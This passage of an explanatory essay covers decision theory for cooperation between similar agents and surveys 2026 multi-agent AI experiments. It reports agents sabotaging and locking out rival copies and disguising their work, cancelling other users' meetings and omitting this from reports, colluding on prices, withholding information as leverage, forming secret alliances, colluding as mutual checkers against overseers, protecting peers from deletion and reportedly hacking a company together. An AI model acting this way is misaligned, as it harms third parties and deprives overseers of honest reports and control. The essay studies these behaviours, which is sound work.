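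Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it should expect to happen given that it performs the act. If the twins always choose alike, A will get 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and the outcomes with payoffs of 5 and 0 will not occur. The friend's advice is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who has seen the twin's move also knows what A will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that causal reasoning treats a choice as an intervention from outside the world. But an agent's deliberation is part of the world, and ignoring what it reveals about similar agents can make the agent's predictions worse.

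Under functional decision theory, a third view, A should choose as if it were setting the output of the decision procedure that both twins run. This also leads A to cooperate. But A must then consider what would happen if a fixed procedure gave an output that it doesn't give, and nobody has yet defined this precisely.

The two main theories disagree less in practice than the example suggests. A causal reasoner who foresees the dilemma before the copy is made has a reason to rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. A causal reasoner can also submit FairBot in a program game, because its choice of program affects what the other program does. The dispute matters when agents resemble each other but can't observe or influence each other's choices.

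Real agents will rarely be exact copies. If the other agent matches A's choice with probability *m*, whichever choice A makes, evidential reasoning gives:

- **cooperating:** 3*m*
- **defecting:** *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m*

Cooperating is better if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If *m* is 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

A record of past agreement isn't enough to establish *m*. If A and B each defect 95% of the time, independently, their choices match in 90.5% of games, well above the threshold, but B still cooperates only 5% of the time when A does. Cooperating is then worth 0.15 to A, and defecting is worth 1.2. A needs to know whether B would be more likely to cooperate when A does.

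### Agents that predict their own choices

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, describes how agents could learn such connections instead of taking them as given. An ordinary Bayesian learner has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as something separate. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which contains both the environment and the agent itself. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as everyone else's, and treats each action it takes as evidence about which universe it is in:

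P(B's move | history, A's move) = Σ P(universe | history, A's move) × P(B's move | universe, history)

A's move and B's simultaneous move are connected only because A's move makes some universes in this sum more probable than others. A's move doesn't cause B's in any of them. If A thinks it may be in a universe where B runs the same policy, A's cooperation is evidence that B is cooperating too. The paper calls such overlap between policies functional similarity. It can arise when agents have a common origin, such as the same base model, or when they have found similar solutions to the same problem.

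In the paper's main example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. They don't know that they are identical. Each gives a prior probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a set of possible policies. Let *m<sub>k</sub>* be the probability that a policy drawn in this way defects in each of the first *k* rounds, if its opponent does too. The agents defect at first and switch permanently to cooperation after *k* rounds, where *k* is the first value for which

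α > *m<sub>k</sub>* / (1 + *m<sub>k</sub>*)

Suppose that α is 0.1 and that *m<sub>k</sub>* is 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 after rounds one to four. After three rounds, the right-hand side is 0.111, so the agents still defect. After four it is 0.059, so they cooperate from the fifth round onwards. With each round of matching moves, coincidence becomes less likely relative to similarity as an explanation. But if a fifth of the possible policies defect forever against a defector, the right-hand side never falls below one sixth, and the agents never cooperate. The outcome therefore depends on the agents' prior beliefs, even though the agents are identical to each other in both cases.

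The researchers argue that α should be large, because a universe containing two copies of one agent takes only about half as long to describe as one containing two different agents. They prove that if a learner favours simple universes in the standard way, its beliefs always link its own policy to its environment to some extent. The proof doesn't guarantee that the link is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

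The convergence theorems for repeated games assume that:

- the players repeat the game forever, observe every move and know their own payoffs;
- each player's beliefs give some positive probability to the true universe, including its own policy (a grain of truth);
- those beliefs rule out no possible history or action in advance;
- each player chooses the best policy by evidential reasoning.

Play then converges to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs predict play almost perfectly. If all the agents also start with the same beliefs, play comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium, in which they also share one account of how the others' behaviour would differ if any of them acted differently. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, though it is not a Nash equilibrium.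 Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is an embedded equilibrium for some such account, so the theorems don't rule out permanent defection.

The guarantees are weaker when agents have to learn their rewards from experience. The paper proves that any set of deterministic policies can then form a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. Like an ordinary Bayesian learner, an agent that falsely believes breaking a habit would end all rewards may never test that belief. The idealised agents that satisfy the grain-of-truth condition are also uncomputable, and all need the same oracle, as in the work on reflective oracles.

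### Language models and similarity scores

A simpler approach is to give each agent a score for how similar the other agent is to itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies players whose policies respond to such a score. CliqueBot is an extreme case because it only distinguishes identical agents from different ones, while FairBot doesn't rely on similarity.

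In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a score for how similar the other player was, every model except the old GPT-4o almost always defected. With the score, six models always defected at 0% similarity and began always cooperating at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often because it considered the other player's decision independent of its own, as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and never at 100%. Each condition had only ten answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

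The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs, but the argument that similar players will choose alike became more common as the score rose. Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept that reflects this argument. A player who considers changing strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise to carry on as before. If *b* is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and if *b* is 1, the players choose the best outcome available to exact copies. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only such equilibrium once *b* exceeds one half. This threshold is lower than 5/7 because the other player is already cooperating and has no reason to change, so a player who keeps cooperating takes no risk.

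The models were poor at judging whether a score meant anything. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the prompt stated that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25% of games and Gemma in about 67%.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. The models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores were based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, but almost none when they were based on very difficult exam questions, which the models answered differently. When the models read each other's answers and reasoning on the same exam and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and cooperated far more.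 They may have been recognising a common style of reasoning, which is weak evidence that another model will make the same choice when money is at stake.

### Imitators and outsiders

If agents cooperate with anyone who seems similar, a defector gains by seeming similar. Suppose a fraction *x* of the agents with high scores are imitators who always defect, while the rest choose as A does. Cooperating is then worth 3(1 − *x*) to A, and defecting is worth 1, because both kinds of agent defect if A does. An evidential reasoner should therefore cooperate as long as fewer than two thirds of high scorers are imitators. But an imitator gets 5 from every genuine cooperator it meets, so it always earns more than they do. If successful agents spread, imitators will multiply until cooperation is no longer worthwhile.

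Programs that prove how an opponent will behave are harder to fool because they don't rely on appearances. However, they don't protect agents that cooperate without checking. PrudentBot is designed to exploit such agents. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, defectors could invade a population of unconditional cooperators but not a population of DupocBots.

Reading code doesn't help an agent that is too weak to affect the other's payoff. FairBot can deter A from defecting because its own defection reduces A's payoff from 5 to 1. Suppose instead that A gets 5 by seizing B's resources and 3 by sharing them, whatever B does. Then A will seize the resources no matter which program B submits.

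Resemblance doesn't help B here either, because A is choosing whether to disable B, and B has no corresponding choice. Even a strong agent has a similar problem if it works very differently from A, since A's decision reveals little about what that agent will do. People are poorly placed to benefit from either readability or resemblance, because they can't hand over readable source code and aren't copies of any AI system.

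Cooperation between similar agents can harm those left out. Developers sometimes use one AI system to check another's work, on the assumption that it will report any wrongdoing. Duclaux and colleagues model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the two systems cooperate by staying silent, which harms their overseers. Such cooperation may be easier when the systems know more about each other, so overseers may want to limit what each can learn about the other.

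## What present AI agents do when they meet

Most AI agents in 2026 are language models that use software tools to do tasks for people. They increasingly share codebases, markets and computers with other agents. Unlike FairBot, they can't read another agent's code and prove what it will do, but many of the agents they meet are copies of the same model.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of how such agents handle a conflict. In each episode, the researchers told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

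All the tested models soon assumed someone was deliberately impeding them. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own by shutting down rival processes, locking each other out of the system and disguising their own activity. Some runs ended when one agent removed the others' access, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the agents realised they had conflicting instructions and agreed to a truce. They often apologised, cleaned up their sabotage and asked for a person to step in.

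Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Some of these truces came only after one agent locked the others out and then reversed the lockout.

These agents readily treated each other as agents, but they misjudged each other's goals. The models assumed that a rival that kept overwriting a file was hostile, when it might only have had different instructions. Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model consistently considers how others see things and will react, and attributes the older models' escalation to their failure to do this. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately, as it could have by telling the older models about the others' instructions at the start. Anthropic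 also points to a second factor, whether a model has the judgement to stop and defer to a person when its instructions are ambiguous.

Understanding the others would not be enough to produce a truce if an agent cared only about its own instructions. Suppose an agent values getting its language adopted at 100 and any other result at 0. A truce that leaves the choice to a person is then worth about 33 to each of the three agents, so an agent with a 60% chance of locking the others out would do better to try. Mythos 5 agents sometimes locked the others out and then gave up their advantage, so they probably also cared about something besides their instructions, such as what the people behind the conflicting requests would have wanted.

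In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up their instructions. This resembles Powell's peaceful lottery, and here the losers accepted the result. But the contest was not entirely neutral, because the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem fair to the others and still favour Rust. The agents also settled the matter among themselves, although their instructions had come from someone else.

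The experimenters built the conflict into the task and gave the agents enough control over the system to lock each other out. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would fight in ordinary work, though Anthropic reports that behaviour in real use inspired the experiment. The agents in each run were copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to understand each other's offers. Models from different developers might find a truce harder to reach.

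### Taking what another task is using

In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary kind of conflict, in which an agent needs something that another task is already using. They built 268 cases involving resources such as disk space, files and meeting rooms, and tested 17 models. In one case, a user asked for a room for eight people, but a team's regular meeting occupied the only suitable room. The agent cancelled that meeting, booked the room and reported only that the booking had succeeded.

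In 44.5% of all runs, the agent finished its own task and the existing task failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% for the best combination of model and supporting software to 61.2% for the worst. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and they deliberately interfered more often in those runs (68.5%) than in the rest (36.1%). When agents told the user about the conflict, they stopped and let the user decide only 19.4% of the time.

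The type of conflict made a large difference. The agent completed its task at the other's expense in 13.9% of runs when both tasks could run at once, but more slowly, and in 54.5% when the other task held an explicit lock or reservation. The comparison between *F* and *D* − *K* predicts this difference, because an agent that can still make progress has less to gain by disabling the other task.

Telling the agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced the overall rate only to 38.2%. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues examined for disclosure, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done. They describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in real use. The agents had unusually wide privileges, and the existing tasks could not negotiate or retaliate, so *K* was close to zero.

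### Prices, queues and identical choices

Some of Anthropic's other experiments gave agents a reason to cooperate. In one, between three and eight agents sold the same goods, bought them at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

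Without communicating directly, the agents used a public list of prices to match each other to the penny. The researchers count this as collusion too. Identical prices alone would not prove collusion, because competition can also lead sellers with the same costs to the same price.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Similarity can help evidential reasoners, but it didn't help these agents because they all made the same bad choice.

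A similar failure occurred when agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they sent it automatic requests up to 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Each agent could improve its own chances by asking more often, but their combined requests made the system almost useless.

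Such failures are more sudden when the agents are identical. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of making a mistake. If they err independently, one or two usually make it at any time and the rest can compensate, but if they always choose alike, all 30 make it together one time in 20. Agents in the experiments sometimes came close to choosing alike. When 30 copies of a model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name.

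Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and developers. A shared forum where agents can agree on rules might also help, but whether they use it well depends on the model and its instructions.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

The queue and the Prisoner's Dilemma reward agents for acting against the group. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that incentive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten instances of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete their tasks. An agent could share a piece without losing anything, and could see who held each piece it lacked. The researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

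A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for every missing piece, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as it was finished. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated either the requests, so that the agents only had to answer, or the answers, so that the agents only had to ask and submit their work.

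| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information well but was poor at asking for it and finishing tasks. The main problem with o3 was unwillingness to share, since it did almost perfectly when the system answered for it. Its private notes between moves support this. In 39.3% of them, o3 explicitly discussed withholding information or using it as leverage, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did in theirs. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game required bargaining.

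The separation is less clear for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the normal game, but its output fell by two thirds when the system made requests automatically. The number of requests may have overwhelmed it, in which case the low score does not show that it was unwilling to help.

Different remedies worked for different models. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, while a short list of what to do at each step doubled GPT-5 mini's. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped several models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the newest systems. They show that a system can still treat its partners as rivals when it understands a shared goal and loses nothing by helping to achieve it.

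### Secret alliances

Agents can also be too willing to cooperate at others' expense. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic advice for the two of them. They told the agents that the tool was unfair to the other players, and both partners had to consent. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused.

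When the offer described the same tools neutrally, as private and exclusive but not as unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the advice 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time. Acceptance among the larger models fell to 16% or less when the offer raised ethical concerns. The models' choices therefore depended heavily on wording, and someone recruiting an agent for a secret alliance has no reason to call it unfair.

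Removing the instruction to win also changed how some models behaved. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. Claude's firm refusals also prevented most of the alliances that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 sought through the secret advice, because both usually chose Claude as their partner.

Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small models use the tools in games. In one game, players put cards face down and say what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. When two players could talk privately, they shared their hands and agreed not to challenge each other. They challenged 31% of the time, compared with 98% without the private channel, and their average score tripled. The secret advice result is weaker evidence because the advice told partners not to challenge each other.

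Collusion can also continue after the incentive for it ends. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, had pairs of agents check each other's work under a rule that required more evidence than they could send. Only rejecting the work obeyed the rule, but approving it usually earned a higher reward. After each pair had learned to approve, Cahyono told them that the reward had stopped. The three models tested still approved the work in 56%, 100% and 97% of later rounds.

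Replacing one partner didn't solve the problem either, because most pairs soon colluded again while the reward continued, even when the newcomer was a different model. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion, and so did letting them send all the required evidence. After the second change, the agents wrongly approved only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work. They seem to have learned a shared shortcut around a rule they couldn't follow, which is less alarming than a lasting alliance against their overseers.

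In April 2026, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reported that every model evaluated sometimes acted to protect another model from deletion without being told to. However, a replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found no significant difference when the colleague at risk was a human employee instead of a model. In July 2026, separate OpenAI agents found a way to communicate and worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

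### Repeated games and shared resources

Agents with no prior loyalty to each other can cooperate if the rules make it worthwhile. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games. When the models played a game only once, all the recent ones almost always defected, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. Defecting in such a game follows the instruction, so the result is weak evidence of the models' own inclinations.

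The researchers then added four kinds of rules, each of which can in theory support full cooperation between selfish players. Players could meet repeatedly, or change partners but see each new partner's past moves. They could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, or sign contracts to pay each other for particular moves. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulation in which the models that earned more became more common.

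| Rule added | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated meetings | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Partner's record visible | 0.32 | not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition made the outcome worse when no rule was added, but led to almost full cooperation when there were repeated meetings, mediators or contracts. Reputation worked much less well. The average fell further, to 0.23, when players also saw the records of their partner's earlier partners, which should help them tell cheating from justified punishment. The models apparently had trouble using the extra information.

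In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategies competed in populations where successful ones spread. When each type started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two. Random mistakes in 10% of moves helped the aggressive strategies in every case. Because the prompts specified each strategy's attitude, the experiment measures how well the models write such strategies, not how aggressive their strategies would be without that instruction.

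Larger groups are harder, since an agent can't easily punish one cheat among many. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write selfish and public-spirited strategies for anonymous games with no communication. They simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best, the groups ended up here:

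| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster together | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

Small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance. These groups earn so much that others copy them, even though a selfish agent does better than its neighbours within a mixed group. Groups of 64 almost never consist entirely of cooperators, so selfishness spread at that size. The simulation allows no reputations, contracts or punishment of individuals. These conditions fairly describe many agents using one online service, but not a small team.

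Resource sharing can fail in small groups too. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents, each with the goal of keeping its own electricity running, drew too much from a shared reserve that could have sustained them all. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that, when a resource was scarce, using different models and letting each learn from experience made dangerous overloads more common. When the resource was plentiful, the same changes reduced overloads to almost zero. The agents in that study were small models that were not told how much capacity was available or how many others were trying to use it.

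### Whether capability brings cooperation

More capable models seem to be better at judging what others know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four informants, one of which sometimes lied. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. In a group version, the facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent held private facts that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups' errors came mostly from difficulty in sharing private knowledge and trusting what others shared.

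An agent that understands others better can use that understanding to obstruct them as well as to cooperate. It has to understand its rivals to disguise its work from them, and the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. In Xie and colleagues' tests, three successive versions of the Chinese model GLM, using the same supporting software, completed their task at another agent's expense in 33%, 38% and 47% of runs. They deliberately interfered in 53%, 44% and 57% of runs, with no steady rise. The newer versions may therefore have become better at completing the task without becoming much more willing to interfere.

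Agents can avoid conflict without cooperating. When Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a game together, the older models kept making changes that clashed, then abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general ability and its score when help was free, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the newer models defected more than GPT-4o when defection was rewarded, but they were much better at using a mediator. With a mediator, Gemini 3 Flash's average payoff was 0.87, compared with 0.24 for GPT-4o. Capability seems to help agents do what the incentives reward, and incentives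 also mattered greatly in the simulated nuclear crises.

Comparing models in these studies does not isolate the effect of capability, because developers change models' training and abilities together. Mythos 5's high rate of truces could come from a better understanding of the other agents, from training that made it more likely to give way, or from both.
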